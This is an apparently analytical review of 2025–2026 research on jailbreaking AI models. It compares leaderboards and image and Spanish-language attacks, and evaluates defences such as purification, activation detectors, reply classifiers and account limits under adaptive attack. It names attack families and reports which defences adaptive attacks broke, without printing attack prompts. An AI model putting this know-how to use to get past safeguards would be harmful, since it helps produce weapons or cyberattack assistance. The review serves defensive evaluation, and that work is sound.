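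The settings probably didn't favour the winners. Timm and colleagues say that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, and they ran Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at their highest reasoning level throughout. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at a medium level in the first round, and no template got past that round and went on to qualify as universal. (More reasoning may not help with images, since the thinking version of Qwen3.5-9B refused harmful pictures much less often than the ordinary version.)

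A more serious limitation is that all the templates were fixed in advance. The researchers left out methods that adjust an attack in response to the target's replies or internals, including GCG, because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. They say such methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. The graders also didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct. Timm and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that jailbreaks degrade answers less as models become more capable, so there is little reason to assume the answers were useless.

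The ranking agrees with other evidence. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which it tested in the week of 29 June, so the results for Anthropic and OpenAI don't depend on a single release. In August, F5 (2026), a company that sells AI security products, placed Claude Fable 5 at the top of its own security ranking and Grok 4.5 at the bottom.

Earlier models from OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, show a similar gap. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (January 2026) gives worst-case safety scores under text attacks of 82% for GPT-5.2, 12% for ByteDance's Doubao 1.8 and 4% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Fixed templates often failed in that study, while attacks that split a harmful goal over several turns were much more successful. This is another reason not to treat FAR.AI's zeros as proof of security.

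A new version of a model isn't always safer than the last. Ten of the expert's templates were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four domains Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more.

### Did FAR.AI test images or sound?

FAR.AI's results mostly concern text. Of the 67 techniques in its collection, 17 change the form of the request. Timm and colleagues give the example of changing the medium by turning text into a picture of that text. They group templates that use such pictures with all the others, so the leaderboard can't show whether a model is weaker when a request arrives as a picture. It also isn't evidence about recordings, video or photographs of harmful scenes.

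This matters most for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models with no universal jailbreaks. Both have resisted a wide range of text prompts, but the comparisons of open models showed that a model that refuses well in text may not do so in other forms.

### Does adding an image help the attacker?

*Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) compared text prompts with prompts that included an image on four commercial models. Experienced testers had written 363 scenarios about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour, each in a text version and a version with an image. Translators put both into Mexican Spanish. The researchers sent every version to the models between October 2025 and January 2026. Nine native speakers of each language rated the replies from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), producing 52,272 ratings. Any rating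 above 1 counted as a successful attack.

| Model | English, text | English, with image | Spanish, text | Spanish, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.6% | 10.9% | 12.3% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5 | 17.7% | 18.6% | 10.5% | 12.0% |
| Pixtral Large | 55.4% | 45.5% | 33.3% | 30.7% |
| Qwen Omni | 30.5% | 31.9% | 36.4% | 34.8% |

Adding an image raised the success rate on GPT-5 in both languages and on Qwen Omni in English, but by no more than 1.5 percentage points. It lowered the rate in the other five comparisons, by as much as 9.9 points on Pixtral Large in English.

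On average, images gave these attackers little or no advantage, but in 211 of the 363 scenarios the image was harmless and the text carried the harmful request. Another 89 put the text inside the image, and only 63 used a harmful image with an innocent or ambiguous caption. If an image's content matters more than its presence, as Wang and colleagues found, averaging over mostly harmless images will hide most of the effect.

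The rates also depend on a very low threshold for success. A reply that one rater considered mildly harmful counted as much as detailed help with a crime. This is probably one reason GPT-5's rate with images was 18.6% here but 2.2% in tests by Wang and colleagues, who counted only help that someone could act on. The prompts also differed, and Ford and colleagues found that the choice of scenario affected results more than the choice of model.

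### English and Spanish

The ranking of the models changed with the language. Across both kinds of prompt, Pixtral Large was the most vulnerable in English, at 50.5% against 31.2% for Qwen Omni. In Spanish, Qwen Omni was slightly more vulnerable than Pixtral Large, at 35.6% against 32.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at about 11% in both languages. An English test could therefore mislead a company choosing a model for Mexican customers, at least about the weaker models.

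Role play and other persuasive wording worked less well in Spanish, while harmful pictures with innocent captions worked relatively better. Ford and colleagues infer that models fail on wording and on pictures through separate mechanisms, and that safety training responds mainly to English patterns of persuasion.

I don't think the data establish this. Prompts with images succeeded less often overall in Spanish than in English (22.6% against 26.7%), so the claim about pictures rests largely on the 63 scenarios with harmful pictures. Different raters also scored the English and Spanish replies. Ford and colleagues point out that if the Spanish-speaking raters had simply been more lenient, every model's rate would have fallen, but Qwen Omni's rose. That rules out uniform leniency, but one panel may still have been stricter about certain kinds of content, such as violent pictures, which some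 models might produce or describe more often.

The attacks succeeded less often in Spanish than in English on two models and about equally often on a third. These results also conflict with the idea that safety training covers English best. If it did, refusals should be weaker in Spanish, as Derner and Batistič found for Slovenian. The difference may arise because Spanish is a much more common language than Slovenian, and because a translated role play may be less persuasive than one written in Spanish from the start.

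### Have newer versions improved?

An earlier study tested the previous generation of the same four model families with the same scenarios, in English only. Ford and colleagues say that success rates have since fallen in three of the families, but they compare the old English rates with new rates averaged over English and Spanish, and the Spanish results lower some of those averages. For GPT, they report a fall from 19.2% to 14.7%, but the new rate in English alone is 18.1%. These are the English results for both generations.

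| Older and newer model | Text, older | Text, newer | With image, older | With image, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.3% | 11.6% | 7.0% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 30.1% | 17.7% | 8.4% | 18.6% |
| Pixtral 12B, Pixtral Large | 63.6% | 55.4% | 61.2% | 45.5% |
| Qwen VL Plus, Qwen Omni | 31.9% | 30.5% | 45.4% | 31.9% |

Text attacks became less successful in all four families. Attacks with images became more successful on Claude and more than twice as successful on GPT. The increase on GPT cancelled nearly all of its improvement on text. A company that tracked only its text results would have missed these increases. One possible reason for them is that the newer models understand images better and so refuse less readily to work with them. The raters' standards may also have shifted between the studies, although the guidelines were the same.

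GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were already several versions old when FAR.AI tested them in mid-2026, so these rates are weak evidence of how well later flagship models resist. Most of the evidence on image attacks against those later models comes from their developers.

### What do the developers disclose?

OpenAI regularly tests how its models handle images. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) describes a test of prohibited requests that combine text and images. GPT-6 Astra generally gave safe replies more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. It did worse on hateful content, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (7 October 2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (26 October 2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, each have a section on vision too.

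The image test for GPT-6 Astra is useful for comparing successive OpenAI models, but it is limited as evidence about jailbreaks. OpenAI, which introduced the test with ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, describes the inputs as prohibited requests and reports its jailbreak tests in a different section. A good result therefore shows that the model recognises ordinary harmful requests with pictures, but not that it resists someone who uses a picture to disguise a harmful request.

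The jailbreak tests are fairly demanding. One used a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cyberattacks. The prompts were written by models that OpenAI had instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models, and half came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of the training data. In another, the attackers read the target's replies and changed their approach over several turns. The target passed only if it stayed safe in all of a set number of attempts.

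OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of that improvement may come from the choice of prompts, if OpenAI wrote them to jailbreak its earlier models, as it did with those in the fixed set.

Differences between the tests may explain why the 59% looks hard to reconcile with FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI used different prompts and required each template to work on most of a domain's requests. It also sent its prompts to the commercial service, while OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests in its system card on the model alone, without the filters that customers face. Much of the service's resistance may therefore have come from the filters, which can hide a model's weakness until an attacker gets round them.

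Resistance can also decline between releases. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), reports that OpenAI found the two new models had become less resistant to jailbreaks and responded by adjusting which high-risk requests they refuse. Mowshowitz describes the problem as only partly mitigated.

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 in tests covering its usage policy, child safety and other areas, and kept a high rate of harmless replies to single harmful requests. It also reports that, in an automated audit, Mythos 5.1 cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5 and was more willing to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. False claims of authority are a common kind of jailbreak. These findings concern misuse in general, so they can't show whether a harmful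 request is more likely to succeed in a picture than as typed text.

Google's Gemini models have more kinds of input to protect. In its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Google (2025) said that the model could understand sound and video as well as text and images. It also said that model cards give essential information and promised one detailed technical report for each family of models, so readers interested in a particular version may have only a short card to consult.

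Most outside tests of Gemini with audio cover old versions. Enkrypt AI, the security company behind Kumar and colleagues' study, reported significant vulnerabilities in Gemini 2.5 Flash with text, images and audio. By the summer of 2026, FAR.AI was testing Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it gave no separate result for audio. FAR.AI and Ford and colleagues both finished testing before Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 came out, so their results don't cover those models.

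### Are open-weight models weaker?

*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (April 2026) tests both commercial models and models with public weights. It rewrites harmful requests in other styles and measures how often each model complies. These are the attack success rates for nine of the models.

| Model | Weights | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Secret | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Secret | 15.6% |
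| GPT-5.4 Mini | Secret | 22.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Secret | 25.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Public | 29.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Secret | 30.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Public | 55.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Public | 59.5% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | Public | 79.8% |

The closed models did better overall than the open-weight ones, but the two groups overlap, with Qwen 3.5 27B slightly ahead of GPT-5.4. The differences within each group are also large. Among the open-weight models, Mistral's complied nearly three times as often as Qwen's. Larger models were not always safer, since GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both did better than their larger counterparts.

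F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) showed an even smaller gap among the strongest models in August. On its security index, where higher is better, Claude Fable 5 scored 98.0 and Claude Opus 5 scored 94.7. Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra, which has public weights, also scored 94.7, and Qwen3.5-397B scored 93.2, just above GPT-5.4 Mini at 92.4. F5 nevertheless concluded that open models were catching up with closed ones in capability but not in security. The scores are consistent with that conclusion if only a few open models are well trained.

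Ford and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of open and closed models under attacks with images. In English, these attacks succeeded 45.5% of the time against Pixtral Large, whose weights Mistral has released, compared with 18.6% against GPT-5 and 10.9% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. One open model isn't enough to establish a general difference, and images helped the attacker least on Pixtral Large.

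Despite their equal scores, Nemotron-3 Ultra is less protected than Claude Opus 5, because anyone who downloads Nemotron-3 Ultra can retrain it to stop refusing. To do the same to Claude Opus 5, an attacker would first have to steal its weights.

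## Which defences hold up against an attacker who knows them?

To defend a commercial model, the provider may clean the image, screen the request for signs of an attack, train the model to refuse, monitor its internal activity, check the finished reply and close accounts that repeatedly attempt attacks. Researchers usually test such defences on attacks that predate them. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, is a much harder test.

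### Cleaning the image

An optimised image depends on a precise pattern of pixel values. Purification tries to destroy that pattern while keeping the picture recognisable. Qi and colleagues tried this on the images they had optimised against MiniGPT-4, using a method called DiffPure. It mixes the image with random noise and then removes the noise with a diffusion model, the kind of network many image generators use. The diffusion model learned from ordinary pictures, so the picture it restores should be an ordinary one too. The mixing step is

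x′ = √α · x + √(1 − α) · η

where x is the uploaded image, η is the noise and α sets how much of the image survives. At the middle of the three settings tested, the noise has a weight of 0.5 and the image a weight of about 0.87.

The table shows how often MiniGPT-4 produced toxic text, with and without purification. With an ordinary image, the rate was 34.8%.

| Largest change to any colour value (out of 255) | No purification | Noise 0.25 | Noise 0.5 | Noise 0.75 |
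|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 53.6% | 49.8% | 37.5% | 48.1% |
| 32 | 59.4% | 48.8% | 32.7% | 36.1% |
| 64 | 67.2% | 29.9% | 37.1% | 39.3% |
| No limit | 66.0% | 33.8% | 32.8% | 31.0% |

Purification cut the rate for the most harmful image from 67.2% to between 29.9% and 39.3%, about the same as for an ordinary image. Only the middle of the three noise levels brought every image close to the ordinary rate. At the other two, the image with the smallest changes kept most of its effect, although Qi and colleagues say that all three levels work.

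Qi and colleagues still expected adaptive attacks to weaken the defence. They had optimised their images against MiniGPT-4 without the purifier, so the search did not favour patterns that survive noise. An attacker who knows about the purifier can include it in the target and search for an image that still works after cleaning. They cite earlier research that found limits to defences that randomly alter the input.

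Purification also leaves the meaning of a picture intact, including any request written in it. Jia and colleagues tested UniGuard, another defence that purifies inputs, on GPT-4o. It cut the success rate of an attack with distracting images from 23.0% to 3.5%. The success rate fell only from 9.7% to 6.3% for requests written in a picture, and from 56.6% to 49.5% for disguised requests.

The main drawback is having to run a second model on every image. CIDER, a detector that also cleans images with a diffusion model, took 0.75 to 1.38 seconds per input in a comparison described below. Purification does not block any inputs, but it may blur small print or other details that an honest user needs.

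### What an adaptive test changes

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest adaptive test. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, each with a method suited to it. The methods were gradient search, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search guided by a language model, and a contest with more than 500 human participants. The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and checked the successful attacks by hand.

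Most of the defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Against a benchmark's fixed attacks, the rates were as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% for MetaSecAlign. The rates under adaptive attack are as follows:

| Defence | How it works | Aimed at | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text | Prompt injection | Over 95% |
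| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Prompt injection | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety prompt | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to disrupt its own harmful activity | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Prompt injection | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | Prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detectors | Mainly prompt injection | Over 90% each |
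| PIGuard | Separate detector | Prompt injection | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the model can still repeat a secret key | Prompt injection | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | Prompt injection | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

Only two of the 12 defences were designed mainly against jailbreaks, and the tests used text, so the results are indirect evidence about images and sound. The study measured whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that took. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors still stop careless attackers.

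Their results also suggest that, for text, access to the weights isn't the attacker's greatest advantage. They found gradient search unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on the wording. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants had a combined success rate of 100%, meaning that at least one of them broke each case.

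### Detecting an attack

A detector estimates whether an input is an attack before the model answers it. Some detectors use only the input, while others use the model's internal activity, where an attack may leave traces even when it changes the final reply.

Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, report the best results against fixed attacks on images. They trained a simple classifier for each layer of the model to estimate the probability that the input is unsafe. They then trained a small network called an auto-encoder to compress and rebuild the lists of probabilities that harmless inputs produce across the layers. It rebuilds unusual lists badly, so a large error marks the input as a likely attack. The training data contained harmless requests and plain harmful ones, but no jailbreaks.

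Liang and colleagues compared their detector, LoD, with earlier detectors on three open vision-language models and five attacks, including the optimised images of Qi and colleagues. The table shows the share of attacks caught when each detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs. Each range spans the three models' averages.

| Detector | What it examines | Attacks caught | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|
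| LoD | Internal activity at many layers | 99.9–100% | 0.25–0.62 |
| GradSafe | Gradients | 41.1–84.6% | 0.85–1.08 |
| HiddenDetect | Similarity of internal activity to refusal | 8.7–49.9% | 0.39–0.86 |
| JailGuard | Replies to eight altered copies of the input | 1.5–20.9% | 15.2–21.2 |
| CIDER | Match between text and image before and after cleaning | 1.3–4.2% | 0.75–1.38 |

LoD's near-perfect score depends on which harmless inputs it has to tell apart from attacks. When Liang and colleagues used a different set of harmless questions, the average error on all three models was above the threshold they recommend for practical use. For LLaVA, the average was 0.107 and the threshold was 0.075. A service using that threshold would probably flag many ordinary requests of this kind.

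Even a 1% false alarm rate is high for a popular service. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a detector with that rate flags about 100 harmless requests for every attack it catches. Liang and colleagues say that their tests can't anticipate attacks designed to manipulate the model's internal activity, so it is unknown how well LoD would perform against an attacker who knows how it works.

### Safety training with images

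Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests that come with images, as they already do for text. Jia and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on VLGuard, a set of safe and unsafe examples with images. The success rate fell from 15.5% to zero for harmful requests written inside an image, and from 20.2% to 1.2% for requests that split the harm between text and image.

The disguised-request attack's success rate instead rose slightly, from 0.7% to 1.1%. Jia and colleagues suggest that training against some attacks may make a model more vulnerable to others. I think the change is too small to support this. The original rate was probably near zero because LLaVA-1.5 couldn't decode the disguised requests.

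Training takes computation only once and adds no delay afterwards. It can make a model refuse too many harmless requests, though results from Lee, Shu and Xiong suggest that well-chosen examples limit this.

Training on a fixed collection of attacks has worked poorly against adaptive attackers. Nasr and colleagues tested three trained defences, and all three failed almost completely. The researchers draw a parallel with image classifiers, which became meaningfully robust only when developers generated fresh attacks against them throughout training. Even then, the classifiers became robust only to the kinds of attack used.

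That method is hard to apply to multimodal models. In 2023, Qi and colleagues judged that it would take too much computation to be practical for models of this size. It is also usually designed for attackers who change each pixel only slightly, and someone attempting a jailbreak has little reason to keep to that limit.

### Changing or monitoring internal activity

Some defences act while the model generates its answer. CoCa computes the model's next-token probabilities with and without a written safety instruction, then amplifies the difference. In Jia and colleagues' tests on LLaVA-1.5, it cut the success rate of requests that split the harm between text and image from 20.2% to 0.3%. Computing two sets of probabilities for each token could nearly double the computation needed for a reply.

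These results come from fixed attacks, and similar defences have failed adaptive tests. One of these is JBShield, which checks a text model's internal activity for signals of harmful subject matter and of jailbreaking, and flags a prompt only when both are strong. Its developers had reported that no GCG-based attack succeeded on Llama-3-8B in some settings.

In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) designed an attack specifically against JBShield. The attack succeeded 46.2% of the time on average and 53.4% in its best setting. Recalibrating JBShield with more or fewer examples didn't fix the problem, and in one case the success rate rose to 64.1%. With JBShield's mitigation step, which steers the model towards a safe reply, the best attack in the main tests still succeeded 30.7% of the time.

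The two researchers then built a replacement, which they call Representation Trajectory Verification. It measures how closely the model's activity matches the refusal direction at three layers and at the last five tokens of the prompt, giving 15 numbers. Ordinary harmless prompts produce one typical pattern and plain harmful prompts another. A jailbreak tends to match neither, because it suppresses refusal at some layers without fully controlling the others. The score is

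M = min(d₊, d₋)

where d₊ is the distance from the harmless pattern and d₋ the distance from the harmful one. Both distances take into account how much the 15 numbers normally vary and how they vary together. The defence flags a prompt when M exceeds a threshold. The median score was 2.7 for both kinds of ordinary prompt and 7.1 for the prompts made to defeat JBShield.

The new defence caught all 164 of those attack prompts with its threshold set to flag 5% of ordinary prompts. Derya and Sunar then gave an attacker full knowledge of the defence. The best new attack succeeded on 7% of requests and needed 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield.

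This is a much better result than JBShield's, although the two rates aren't quite comparable. The 53.4% covers only the 88 of 100 requests for which the search produced a candidate prompt, so the attack worked on about 47 of the 100. Most searches against the new defence ran close to their limit of 600 steps. Longer searches might succeed more often, but the successful ones needed only 181 steps on average, which suggests that extra steps would help with few requests.

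Other kinds of attack are a bigger concern. Without any adaptation, the new defence caught 58% of prompts from PAIR, which uses another model to repeatedly reword the request in natural language, and 72% from AutoDAN, which also produces readable text. JBShield caught 77% and 97% respectively, though it had seen examples of each kind of attack. The 7% therefore covers one family of optimised suffixes, not the best an informed attacker could do.

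The defence adds negligible computation because its measurements come from a pass the model makes anyway. False alarms are a bigger drawback, since a 5% rate would mean flagging one ordinary prompt in 20. At a 1% rate, the defence caught only 81% of the prompts made to defeat JBShield. Derya and Sunar tested the defence only on Llama-3-8B and only with text, so its performance on images is unknown.

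### Checking the reply

A filter on the finished reply has an advantage over a filter on the request, because an attacker can disguise the question in many ways but usually needs a readable answer.

Jia and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o give some support to this. Of the 13 defences, the reply checker MLLM-Protector had the best worst case, with none of the four attacks succeeding more than 14.9% of the time. QGuard, the best request filter, cut the success rate of the disguised-request attack from 56.6% to 0.1%, but the attack with distracting images still succeeded 18.7% of the time. ShieldLM, another reply filter, barely changed the success rate of disguised requests, leaving it at 56.3%. Success rates also don't show whether a filter is usable, because a filter that blocked every reply would reduce them to zero.

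Anthropic has published better evidence on the drawbacks of its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen both requests and replies. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version increased the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations (about 19 more refusals) and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage version. A simple classifier examines the model's internal activity during every exchange, and a second one, built from Claude Haiku 4.5, checks more thoroughly. The system refused 0.05% of requests in real traffic, and its extra computation was 3.5% of what the previous generation needed.

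Testers found no universal jailbreak that got the protected model to answer all eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. This is stronger evidence than a test on fixed prompts, because testers can change their approach when one fails. But the standard for a successful attack was demanding, and a jailbreak that got full answers to only seven of the eight questions would not have met it.

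### Limiting accounts that keep trying

A provider can count suspicious requests and slow down, warn or suspend the account that sends them. This reduces the number of attempts, though it doesn't make any single attempt less likely to work. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. If the provider closes the account after ten attempts, the chance is just under 10%.

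The attacker can restore the original odds by opening 20 accounts, so the protection depends on how hard it is to open them. The protection would affect automated searches most. In its first round of tests, FAR.AI tried 1,500 templates on 40 requests each, or 60,000 harmful prompts per model.

The benefit of account limits is easier to calculate than to measure, because outsiders can't see how many attackers a provider has stopped. The limits add almost no delay or computation, but they can get honest users suspended when a filter makes mistakes. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests and its errors are independent. Someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests then has a 39% chance of at least one flag, but only a 1.4% chance of three or more. Suspending accounts only after several flags therefore protects honest users, but it also gives attackers a few more tries.

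Strict limits also hinder safety research. *A Coin Flip for Safety* covers only open models, partly because of suspensions.

### Do several layers add up?

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, both miss only 1% (0.10 × 0.10). If they miss exactly the same attacks, 10% still get through. Real filters fall between these two cases. If the second misses half of the attacks that the first missed, 5% get through, five times as many as with independent errors. In one mode, for example, the errors of OpenAI's two checks on generated images were fairly close to independent.

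False alarms also add up. Two filters that each block 1% of harmless requests together block about 2%, unless they block the same ones.

All these figures describe attacks that were not chosen to get past the filters. An adaptive attacker looks for prompts that every layer misses, so the average miss rate can be a poor guide to the attacker's success. Nasr and colleagues found that combining detectors did not solve the problem, and their attacks still got past both the detectors and the model.

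Timm and colleagues nevertheless recommend layering defences, with separate filters for requests and replies, and monitors for the model's reasoning and internal activity. They say the filters should also read encoded text and text inside images, and take the whole conversation into account. They attribute the strong results of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to more than a year of work on such systems.

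The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Nasr and colleagues gave their automated search each detector's verdict and confidence score, along with a large computing budget. A customer of a commercial service may see only a refusal and not know which layer caused it. Layers can therefore make an attack slower and more expensive without making it impossible. FAR.AI used fixed templates, so its results don't establish how these systems would fare against the kind of search that defeated the 12 defences.

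### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* observes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. In July 2026, FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, an attempt to set at least a lower limit. FAR.AI asks developers to use reasonable, state-of-the-art defences so that no known or easily found version of the jailbreaks listed in the standard reliably produces usable help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

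Timm and colleagues say that failing the standard proves that a model lacks state-of-the-art security, but a model that meets it may still be insecure. The standard covers only fixed attacks, and even for those, FAR.AI tested 1,500 of the more than 100 million combinations that the listed techniques allow.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, which seems a reasonable use for a test that identifies weak products. The post also says that every weakness FAR.AI found already has a defence and that security today is "a choice, not a limit of technology". This is plausible for the fixed attacks in the standard, since two companies' models resisted all of those tested, but that result doesn't show that the claim holds for adaptive attacks.

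### Removing dangerous training data

Qi and colleagues point out that filters and account limits offer no protection when attackers run a downloaded copy of the model themselves. The copy keeps its safety training, but further training can remove it. A developer can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model can provide less harmful information if it stops refusing.

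The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights are public, to limit misuse. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%.

Hacking may be especially hard to remove from a model because it draws on general programming ability, which developers want to keep. Removing training data could work better for dangers that depend on a few specialised facts, which a model is less likely to infer. This defence adds no delay and causes no wrongful refusals, but it denies the knowledge to honest users, such as security staff who need to understand attacks. An attacker who has the removed documents can also supply them in the prompt or train a downloaded copy of the model on them.
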